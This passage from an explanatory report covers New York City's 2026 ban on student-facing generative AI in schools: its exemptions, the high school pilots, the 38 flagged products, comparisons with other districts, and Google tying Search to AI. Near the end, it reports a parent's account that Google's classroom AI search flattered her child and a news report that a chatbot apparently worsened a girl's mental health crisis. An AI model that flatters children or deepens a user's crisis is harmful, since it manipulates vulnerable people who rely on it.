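The ban covers only generative AI, so a math program that gives a child harder exercises after several right answers is presumably still allowed if it only picks from prewritten questions. Teachers may also lead a class in using a computer or smart board. The DOE did not explain whether a fifth-grade teacher may put a chatbot's answer on the board for the class to critique, which would be a sensible way to teach children that chatbots make mistakes.

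The screen-time limits are mandatory only through second grade, where pupils get no individual time on a computer or tablet in class. The DOE recommends, but does not require, a maximum of 30 minutes a day in third through fifth grade and 45 minutes in sixth through eighth. High schools have no limit. According to Chalkbeat, some districts allow devices from third grade partly because state testing starts that year and pupils increasingly take the tests on computers.

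The DOE's text lists several exceptions that apply only to the screen limits, including tests, remote-learning days and "centrally approved instruction" such as e-books, robotics and coding. BetaNYC lists some of these as exemptions from the AI ban too, and attributes a similar list to The New York Times. If that were right, the central office could approve a generative AI program for second graders, and the ban would be much weaker. Officials may have told reporters something broader than the DOE's text, or the reporters may have combined the two lists.

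City Hall also banned companion chatbots in every grade. The NYC Mayor's Office mentioned this ban in one sentence of its announcement, and the DOE's written policy does not mention it. BetaNYC calls it the widest and least discussed part of the policy. Its immediate effect is probably small, because younger pupils are not allowed to use generative AI at school anyway and high school students may use it only in approved programs. The ban would matter more if the city later loosened those limits. It does not stop teenagers from confiding in chatbots on their phones at home.

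After-school programs are another gap. Outside organizations that teach in school buildings during school hours must follow the policy, but the DOE promised only "guidance" to after-school providers, many of which answer to a different city agency. A third grader who may not use an AI tutor during the school day could conceivably use one in an after-school program.

### What high school students may use

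All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI during the year. The lessons cover how AI works, bias, privacy, effects on careers and appropriate uses in school. The policy guarantees most students no other AI instruction.

Students in career and technical programs may also use AI tools that their coursework requires, if a teacher supervises. The DOE set no limit on how many students may do this or for how long. These students and those in the five pilot programs take a longer AI literacy course.

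| Pilot program | What students do with it | Time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence, in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos that their teacher selects | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
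| Playlab | Use AI applications made for one assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI solutions to problems in their community | One period a week for a semester |

City Hall presented most of these times as maximums, and Mamdani promised at the press conference that no student would spend more than 45 minutes a week on a pilot. The DOE calls them "examples of expected usage", which is a weaker commitment. Its figures for Brisk are also inconsistent, since one or two weekly sessions of 10 to 15 minutes would total 10 to 30 minutes, but the DOE gives a total of 20 to 40.

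Even at the full 45 minutes a week, a student would spend about 27 hours on a pilot over a 36-week school year. A student using Quill would spend nine hours.

High schools don't have to take part, but any of them may apply for any of the pilots. The DOE decides case by case, and each student may be in only one pilot. City Hall limited the pilots to general education classes, five classes per school and 50,000 students across the city. It correctly described 50,000 as about 5 percent of the public school population, but Chalkbeat's figure of roughly 17 percent of high school students is more informative because younger students aren't eligible.

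The limit of five classes per school will probably restrict the pilots more than the limit of 50,000 students. Five classes of 30 make 150 students, so more than 330 schools would have to fill every place to reach 50,000. If fewer schools apply, the pilots will be much smaller.

Mamdani also said that none of the five programs was a chatbot. That is reasonable if he meant that students would not get ChatGPT or Claude, the examples he gave. But Edia coaches students through problems, and the DOE chose some of the tools because they help teachers make AI for students to use. A student using one of these may well type questions to a machine and read its replies.

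The DOE chose the pilots partly because they had passed its privacy and security review and partly because it wanted writing and math tools with which "the student does their own thinking". It was right to look for that, given that students in Turkey lost ground with a chatbot that gave answers but not with one that gave hints. The DOE did not name proof that a product improves learning as a criterion, although Mamdani said teachers had vouched for the programs.

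K-12 Dive reported that Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, was hopeful that the pilots would produce local evidence on whether the tools help. They could, but the DOE was still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan" when it published the policy. Schools that volunteer are likely to have more enthusiastic teachers than schools that don't, so simply comparing the two would overstate the software's benefits. The DOE could avoid this by choosing at random among the classes that apply, or by starting some of them a semester later.

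### Exemptions, and what teachers may do

The policy does not apply to assistive technology in a pupil's special education plan (IEP) or 504 plan. Ailish Brady, Mamdani's education adviser, gave the example of a pupil with severe cerebral palsy who types using a camera that tracks their eye movements. Such a pupil may use a screen for as long as it takes to write a paper. Brady said in the NYC Mayor's Office transcript that if a teacher thinks a tool outside the plan would help, the teacher can raise it with the school's IEP coordinator.

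The exemption for pupils learning English is vaguer. They keep access to "other necessary tools", a phrase the DOE did not define. Brady's example was Hello App, which the department created to translate between teachers and pupils or their parents. A sixth grader who arrived from Ecuador last month can presumably use that, but it is less clear whether the child may practice English conversation with an AI program. Such practice might be useful, but it is close to what the city banned for the rest of the class.

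The September ban changed little for teachers. They may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. The main prohibitions on the March red list remain, including those on using AI for grading and for decisions about pupils. Samuels said the guidance to teachers "stands where we were in March".

It is still unclear whether teachers may consult AI when they grade. In March the DOE had allowed AI to supply "advisory" information as long as the teacher decided the grade. The September text simply rules out AI for grading. If Samuels is right that nothing changed, a teacher may still look at an AI assessment of an essay before marking it, but a careful teacher who read only the new text would not.

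The ban leaves more to teachers than some critics seem to have recognized. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who now heads the Robin Hood Foundation, an antipoverty charity, told Chalkbeat that a blanket ban "without exceptions" was the wrong decision. He pointed out that educators were using technology to generate lessons for parents to use with their children at home, which the new rules still allow. It is less clear whether they allow his other example, faster feedback on classroom assignments, particularly if the program gives the feedback directly to the child.

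### The review of classroom software

City Hall promised an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool in the schools, whether or not it contains AI, and said the city would bar any tool that was not "mission-critical to learning". Taken literally, that standard would bar even attendance software, which is useful to a school but hardly critical to learning.

Reviewers are supposed to consider whether the vendor is accountable for safety and transparency, whether the product is ethical, what earlier research found, how the product affects teaching, and what users think of it. City Hall set no deadline for finishing the review. The DOE also did not yet have a way to assess all of these factors, since its existing ERMA review covers only privacy and security.

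It is somewhat unclear whether the public will see the standards. Klein quoted Mamdani as saying that they "have to be public", but City Hall's transcript of the same sentence has "followed" instead of "public".

The city made a more definite change to new purchases. Principals could resume buying software on September 2 after a freeze of nearly two months, but the DOE's technology, legal and contracts staff now do an extra check of every request for educational technology under $25,000. Such small purchases were one way for a product to enter schools without a vote of the Panel for Educational Policy. The check gives the central office a chance to block these purchases, although none of the three teams specializes in how children learn. Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates warned principals that the reviews would "take some time".

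The DOE largely left compliance with the policy to schools. Asked how the city would enforce it, Mamdani said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers, and he named no penalty. Parents with a concern can go to the principal, the school's leadership team or their Community Education Council. BetaNYC objected that the city had published no formal complaint procedure, appeals process or directory of the products each school uses.

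### Who advises on the next policy

The city also announced a Technology in Schools Coalition, which is separate from the AIM Coalition, though both want to influence the same decision. City Hall said the new coalition would include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. Its job is to assess the moratorium and the pilots and recommend what schools should do in later years. The DOE expects the coalition's report in April 2027.

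Two members of the coalition identified themselves in City Hall's release. Robert Carroll, a state Assembly member from Brooklyn, wants a law to keep most AI out of elementary and middle schools. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC wants high school students to have more of it. If the other members are as divided, the coalition may struggle to agree on anything specific.

The coalition's recommendations do not bind the city. Mamdani and the chancellor will decide whether to extend the ban, and the DOE did not promise to put their decision to a vote of the education panel. April is also early for a report, because the coalition will have had about seven months of school to look at and students will not yet have taken their end-of-year exams. But a June report would come too late for principals, who have to plan their budgets and software purchases before the summer.

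### The petition and the policy compared

The table compares the policy with Haimson's petition.

| | Petition | September 2 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | One year, with a possible extension |
| Grades | All | 2-K through eighth, with limited use in high school |
| AI covered | Student-facing AI, products that mine pupils' data, and new contracts for anything that uses AI | Student-facing generative AI |
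| Teachers' use | No general ban, but no new AI contracts and no tools that mine pupils' data | Planning and office work with approved tools; no grading or decisions about pupils |
| Exemptions | None | Pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English, high school career programs and pilots |
| Screen time | No request | No individual devices through second grade; recommended limits through eighth |
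| Public say in what follows | No role specified; the mayor and chancellor would set up a process to assess AI | An advisory coalition that includes parents, teachers and students |

The campaigners got most of what they wanted for younger children and fairly little for teenagers. They also got the screen limits and a formal advisory body, neither of which their petition had requested.

The shorter length may be the most important difference. The campaigners wanted the city to use the pause to set up a process for assessing AI products. Unless the city extends its ban, it will end with the school year even if no such process exists. The petition's moratorium would have lasted a year longer.

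Mamdani told a reporter that he chose one year to give the city time to evaluate the results, and that he would extend or amend the policy if the evidence justified it. He would not say whether parents should expect the limits to loosen. The city can find out within a year whether schools can manage without the banned software. A year is probably too short to find out whether children learn more without it, especially since the only reviews the city announced were an evaluation of the high school pilots and an assessment of the moratorium by an advisory group that had not yet met.

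### Why the coalition wanted more

The AIM Coalition called the policy a step in the right direction. In a statement reported by K-12 Dive, it said it was relieved that the city was ending the use of Amira, disabling Gemini and keeping companion chatbots off school devices. It asked the city to extend the pause beyond the first year, arguing that one year was too short to review products thoroughly and write a lasting policy.

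The coalition criticized the high school pilots most sharply, calling them "dangerous". It said the city was starting them in an unknown number of schools without clear product evaluations, learning objectives or a way for families to opt in or out. This was a little too harsh, since Mamdani had promised "defined learning goals" and the caps limited the pilots' size. But the coalition was right about families' lack of choice. The DOE promised to send guidance to parents whose children are in a pilot class, not to ask their permission.

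Martina Meijer, the MORE member who teaches fourth grade, thought the city had protected the wrong grades, or at least too few of them. She told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers were "extremely vulnerable" because of their mental health crises and people's tendency to use chatbots as free therapy. That is a good argument for the companion chatbot ban, which the city adopted, but a weaker one against 15 minutes a week of reading practice with a teacher in the room.

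Fairplay, the national group that had worked with the coalition in the spring, objected that the policy had too many exceptions and failed to address racial bias and environmental harm. Its campaign director, David Monahan, said in Fairplay's *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) that it was "not too late" for the city to adopt the two-year pause. Fairplay was right that the DOE's policy does not address environmental harm. The department acknowledged that AI can be biased and included the topic in its high school lessons, but it could not yet test products for bias.

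Kelly Clancy was the most disappointed. She complained to Klein that children after second grade faced only "easily ignored recommendations" on screen time, and argued that the policy did not significantly change conditions for children in city schools. She was right about the recommendations, but her second claim is hard to reconcile with the coalition's own relief about Amira, since reading aloud to a teacher instead of a program is a real change in a six-year-old's school day. Kyle DeAngelis, the Harlem third-grade teacher who signed the petition, was "overall very pleased".

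DeAngelis, Meijer and other members also wanted parents, teachers and students to help write the longer-term policy. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, who was not part of the New York campaign, made a similar complaint about the September rules, telling Klein that parents had been promised a voice and "got a policy handed to them after the fact". The thousands of comments the DOE received in the spring were about the March guidance. Parents had no chance to respond to the text of the ban, including the exemptions and pilots that the coalition disliked.

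### Was it the broadest ban in the country?

City Hall titled its announcement the "Nation's Broadest Generative AI Moratorium in Schools", and Mamdani called the policy the most comprehensive of its kind in the country. The ban is the broadest by number of pupils, since it covers nearly 600,000 children, more than the entire enrollment of Los Angeles, the next largest district.

A few hours after Mamdani spoke, the Los Angeles Unified School District said it had barred all its students, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on district devices for the 2026–27 school year. That ban goes further by grade than New York's, which only partly covers high school students. The Los Angeles ban is therefore closer to what the New York petition demanded, although it too lasts only one year.

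The Los Angeles moratorium took AI away mainly from teenagers, while New York's ban took it away mainly from children under 14. Until September, Los Angeles had let students use approved generative AI tools if they were at least 13, had taken lessons in digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's rules, as Merod (2026) reported in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*. Children under 13 were already excluded, at least on paper.

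Los Angeles relied more than New York on technology to enforce its rule. The district uses software to block all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets it gives students, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). New York planned to switch off the AI features of particular products and rely on schools to enforce the rest. A block on devices is easier to check, but neither city's controls cover students' own phones.

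Los Angeles was also stricter on screens in some respects. Months earlier, it had set maximum screen times by grade, while New York only recommends limits, and it had stopped students from choosing their own YouTube videos. But Los Angeles removed devices only through first grade, while New York removed them through second.

Los Angeles did not make its decision very democratically. The school board had not voted on the ban when officials announced it at the first meeting of a committee that was supposed to recommend rules for AI. Education Week reported that one participant expressed discomfort and complained that the decision "didn't really come from the board." Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium. When they learned that the district had already imposed one, they rewrote their speeches on the spot to thank it.

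Mamdani's claim that the policy was "comprehensive" is harder to test than the claim that it was the "broadest", but it had better support. The policy covered pupils' AI use, teachers' AI use, screen time, AI lessons and software purchases all at once, so it could be called comprehensive even though it still let tenth graders use Quill.

Several smaller districts acted earlier or went further. On July 16, seven weeks before New York acted, Fairfax County, Virginia, barred elementary pupils from using generative AI, with narrow exceptions, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026) reports that some districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had also adopted bans by the second week of September. In October, Frederick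 County voted 6 to 1 to restrict AI in pre-kindergarten through twelfth grade, weeks after introducing Google's Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026).

States have mostly chosen other kinds of limits. In September, Florida's Board of Education approved a rule requiring parents to opt in before pupils in public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). The rule gives parents of high school students a choice that New York's pilots do not, though it does not ban the tools. Utah passed a law that stops schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about pupils' learning. New York City has similar rules, but a chancellor can change them by issuing a new document, while Utah's legislature would have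 to repeal a law.

Norway banned AI in primary schools about three months before New York did (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). According to BetaNYC, Norwegian schools keep AI almost entirely away from children under 13, allow supervised use from 14 to 16 and teach older students to use it deliberately. These age divisions are close to New York's but apply nationwide.

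Chicago may go further than New York. Axios reported that in September, candidates for its school board were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium on generative AI. In Albany, Carroll has introduced a bill that would keep most AI out of kindergarten through eighth grade statewide, with exceptions for diagnostic tests and pupils with disabilities, according to News From The States. If the bill became law, the city could no longer end its ban for those grades by letting it expire at the end of the year.

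## What has happened in classrooms since the ban began?

The ban took effect on September 10, the first day of school. To follow it, principals had to know which of their programs used generative AI, but the city had not published a list. They could not easily find out for themselves, because companies keep adding generative AI to ordinary software.

### Deciding what counts

In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, said that a district can hardly turn off generative AI like a light switch. Programs such as PowerPoint and Canva use it to help with pictures and layouts, and some programs now use it instead of an older kind of AI to predict the next word of an email. Lee expected "weird, unexpected edge cases" that nobody considered when writing the policy.

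One such case is Wordly, a translation program for pupils learning English. The DOE flagged it as violating the new policy. The company objected that Wordly does not use generative AI, and pointed out that the policy exempts tools for English learners anyway. These details come from 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign news reports. It gives no specific reason for flagging Wordly, only a general statement from DOE spokesperson Onika Richards that the restrictions target pupils' tools with generative features.

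Samuels's definition of generative AI covers any AI that produces new text on request. A translation tool does that, so the DOE could reasonably include it. But the company's point about the exemption is harder to answer, because pupils learning English are supposed to keep "necessary tools", and a child who cannot yet follow the lesson needs a translation. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, had warned in Axios that broad bans could deprive these pupils and those with disabilities of technology that helps them.

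Clancy called it a "lazy argument" to say that the difficulty of drawing lines was a reason to give up. She expected restrictions to push companies into removing the worst features, and in a few cases they soon did.

### The 38 products

When Mamdani announced the ban, he said the city would disable the AI in 38 programs or stop using them, but did not name them. Reporters asked for the names for more than a month before they got the list, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included widely used reading and math curriculums, tools for assessing pupils, and a chatbot the DOE had developed itself. The reporters contacted the company behind every product, and several companies said they did not use the banned kind of AI and did not know why the DOE had flagged them.

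The DOE told Chalkbeat that it was restricting generative features for pupils, not necessarily barring whole products, and was working with companies to see whether they could switch those features off. Ailish Brady, Mamdani's education adviser, said in September that the city stops using a product if the company cannot do so. The table shows what had happened to some of the products by late October, according to 商傳媒.

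| Product | What it is | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All In Learning | Assessment tool used in more than 100 city schools | The company switched off AI scoring, and the DOE let schools keep the product |
| Magma Math | Online math practice with AI-generated hints | The company switched off the AI, and the DOE approved the product on October 5 |
| Amira | Reading tutor used in more than 200 city schools | The DOE barred the whole product |
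| Teaching Assistant | Chatbot that the DOE built with Microsoft and put in six schools last year | The DOE shut it down |
| Wordly | Translation for pupils learning English | The DOE flagged it, and the company disputes this |
| Read 180 and Arriba la Lectura | Reading programs from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt (HMH) | The DOE flagged them, and HMH says they have no student-facing AI |

Under the ban, pupils can still do Magma Math problems on a screen, but without the AI's hints. The company has also released a paper version. The DOE approved the product 25 days into the school year, which suggests that it was still working out how to apply its policy after classes had started.

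The DOE deserves some credit for applying the rule to its own chatbot. But it had put that chatbot in schools only a year earlier, so it had to change course along with outside companies.

### Amira is out, and HMH is still arguing

In September Brady said that Amira would turn off its AI. Route Fifty reported that the company asked the DOE what the policy meant for its product. By October, officials had decided that Amira could not perform its core function without AI and had barred the product outright.

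That decision gave Garrett and other parents what they had wanted since the winter, but the reported reason for it is incomplete. The city banned only generative AI. A program can recognize a child's speech and play a hint that a person has already approved without generating anything new. But Anthropic has described Amira holding spoken conversations with pupils about what they have read, which sounds much more like what the city banned. It is unclear whether the company offered the DOE a version without those conversations.

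Amira would have lost many of its youngest users even without the ban. The new screen rules generally keep children through second grade off individual devices, and a child needs one to read aloud to the program.

Seven weeks after HMH first denied that its main reading curriculum had any AI for pupils, the company was still denying it, and the DOE had two of HMH's other reading programs on the list. Someone could presumably settle the dispute by logging in as a pupil and trying every feature.

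商傳媒 reported that Haimson warned against trusting companies' descriptions of their own AI and wanted the DOE to examine products independently and more openly. Her warning is sound, and it also applies to companies that say they have switched their AI off. In September it was unclear how officials would check whether they had. The DOE's ERMA review might not show whether a hint came from a textbook author or a language model.

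The list probably misses some products too. Mamdani described the 38 as citywide contracts, which would leave out software that principals buy directly. The DOE's survey of schools might have identified them, but in September the department declined to release the results.

### Who makes sure that schools comply?

The DOE has the most control over products that need its approval. All In Learning and Magma Math changed their software within weeks because they wanted to stay in the city's schools. The DOE has much less control over what happens in a classroom.

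On the first day of school, Samuels told reporters that principals and superintendents would look at how the policy was working "on a daily basis", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school*. He did not expect them to time children's laptop use. "The idea is not to go around and say you're at 31 minutes," he said. That is sensible for a recommended limit, but it means schools may not keep to the limits exactly.

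In October the department said it would look into any allegation that a teacher had ignored the limits on AI. That process depends on someone noticing a violation and reporting it. A parent would have had trouble doing that in September, when the names of the 38 products were still secret.

Many parents were relieved by the new rules, partly because the rules could help them set limits at home. Julia Jackson, a Brooklyn mother of two sets of twins in fourth and fifth grade, was glad to have something to cite in arguments at home. "Then I can point to the rule," she told Chalkbeat. Bora Lee, who has children in fourth and sixth grade, said they were more likely to accept a limit if it came from school.

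Nickel Douglas, whose daughter is in fourth grade in East Flatbush, did not think AI belonged in the classroom but was disappointed by the limits on laptops. She thought her daughter learned more on a laptop, which was also easier to carry than a stack of books. Her daughter had occasionally used ChatGPT when she got stuck on schoolwork. The city's new guidance does not cover the use of AI for homework, so families like hers still have to make their own rules.

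These parents were speaking on the first day, so their comments show what they hoped for and not how the ban has worked.

### Students who want teachers to stop using AI

A month into the school year, some high school students complained that adults were still bringing AI into their classes. In *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026), they described AI-generated slides, quizzes, posters and a schoolwide email.

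Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old senior and a member of the AIM Coalition, came back to school to find a large AI-generated poster of the school mascot, a hawk. Hayes, who loves to draw, pinned a note under it inviting students to sign if they objected. Many did, and the poster eventually came down. Sika Agbkou, a junior, said a computer science teacher used AI to write "exit tickets", the short questions that students answer at the end of a lesson. She thought this was hypocritical because students could not use AI in class.

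None of this appears to break the rules. The city restricted AI that pupils use, and staff may still use approved tools for lesson planning and office work. Richards told Gould that AI was not for "student facing instruction", which could confuse a teacher who has just made slides with it. But she also said planning was allowed, and planning ordinarily includes making slides and writing quizzes.

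The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker than it sounds, because a teacher who has AI write an exit ticket already knows the material, while a student who has AI answer it misses the practice. But Hayes's other objections, including AI's effects on artists and the environment, apply to adults as much as to students.

One of the two more serious complaints came from Yelani Joseph, a junior at a Brooklyn high school, who said the captions on AI-generated slides about pregnancy and periods were "genuine gibberish". Under the city's policy, teachers are responsible for the accuracy and quality of what they produce with AI. If Joseph is right, her teacher was allowed to make the slides with AI but should not have shown them with those captions.

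She also said that teachers run students' work through software that claims to detect AI writing, and that its mistakes could lead to failing grades. The DOE's written policy does not mention these detectors, but it forbids using AI for grading. A teacher who fails an essay only because a detector flagged it would probably be breaking that rule, but one who uses the result as a reason to talk to the student might not be. Agbkou said that two years earlier a teacher had wrongly accused her of using AI on an essay. Her father had to show the teacher the document's history to prove she had written it.

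The students did not name their schools because they feared getting in trouble, so the DOE cannot easily investigate. All three are activists, Hayes with the coalition and the other two with the New York Civil Liberties Union. Hayes is circulating a petition to remove all AI from schools, which goes further than the coalition's petition. Agbkou estimated that students were split about evenly between liking AI and worrying about it.

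Mary Vaccaro, an officer of the teachers' union, said neither adults nor high school students had received enough training in AI, and asked the city to develop courses for older students. The DOE promised training for educators.

### Google ties Search to AI

Bora Lee's older daughter had once used AI to write a paragraph for school, perhaps without meaning to, while searching on Google. This is easy to do by accident because Google Search now puts an AI-written summary on the results page by default and also offers an "AI mode". Klein reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated both features "unacceptable" for children. Los Angeles told its students not to interact with the summaries, but a child can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page.

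On November 3 Google announced that it will turn off Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom for the accounts that schools give their students. The services will stay "entirely off" until a school's administrators turn them on, according to the announcement quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). The change starts next year, possibly before New York's moratorium ends.

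This is close to what the campaigners wanted for Gemini, because students would get the chatbot only if an administrator turned it on.

But schools that refuse the AI tools will also lose Search (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). Students who try to use it will see a message from their school saying it is unavailable. Google's reason is that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (TechRadar, *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*). *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (Mills, 2026) attributes this explanation to Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education.

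The explanation is not very convincing. Google ran Search for about 25 years without AI-written summaries, so it could clearly offer schools a version without them. It may not want the trouble of maintaining one, but that is a business decision. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an education technology critic who thought Google was trying to force people to use AI and asked, "But from a pure learning angle, why?"

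Google's change will conflict with New York City's rules for younger pupils. An AI summary that appears when a fifth grader looks up volcanoes is student-facing generative AI, which the city does not allow in that grade. The DOE would have to stop using Google Search for these pupils, make an exception for it, or persuade Google to reverse the change. It could also switch to a search engine that lets users turn AI answers off.

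*Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026) reports that Mamdani accused Google of using its dominance to force AI into schools. Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission chair who co-chaired his transition team, made a similar accusation.

### The rally on November 11

Eight days after Google's announcement, the AIM Coalition rallied outside the company's offices on Washington Street in Manhattan. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), an openly sympathetic account, reports that about 50 people came, including many parents with small children. Other groups held similar rallies the same day in cities including Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

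David Siffert, a newly elected state Assembly member, was not very worried about losing Search and said schools could find another service. State Senator Andrew Gounardes promoted his New York Focus Act, a bill to regulate screens, AI and other technology in schools. Garrett carried a sign quoting Mamdani: "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children."

Clancy spoke about a news report that Google's chatbot had apparently made a girl's mental health crisis worse. She also said the AI search in Google Classroom had talked to her own child like a flattering chatbot. City officials had told advocates they would disable Gemini. If the exchange with Clancy's child happened on a city school account after September 10, the city had failed to shut off some of Google's AI for a child it was supposed to protect.

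Some of the protesters were also angry with the teachers' union. That morning, the national and city unions had announced that Anthropic was joining the privacy standard they had agreed on with Microsoft in September. Members of Class Struggle Education Workers held a sign demanding that the UFT stop working with "AI-tycoons". Pak complained that the unions' announcement did not mention any harm from AI except harm to privacy.

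### The pilots and the advisory group

The high school pilots, which the coalition wanted Mamdani to cancel, had not begun when Gould reported on October 8. The following week, Haimson (2026) objected in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* that the DOE had approved products for the pilots. In mid-November, Pak still described the pilots as something the mayor was planning. In late November, the DOE's website gave no start date or number of participating schools, and the department was still developing its plan for evaluating the pilots.

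The Technology in Schools Coalition, which is supposed to help the city decide what to do after this school year, was also at an early stage. In late November Samuels wrote that the DOE "is forming" the group and told readers to check back for the launch of its website. The department had posted no list of members or meeting dates there, but it still expected a report with recommendations in April 2027.

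That leaves little time to learn from the pilots. If a class started using Quill at the beginning of February, its students would have had about eight weekly sessions by April, or two hours in total. The Intel program takes a semester, so if it starts in the spring, students will still be working on their projects when the report is due.
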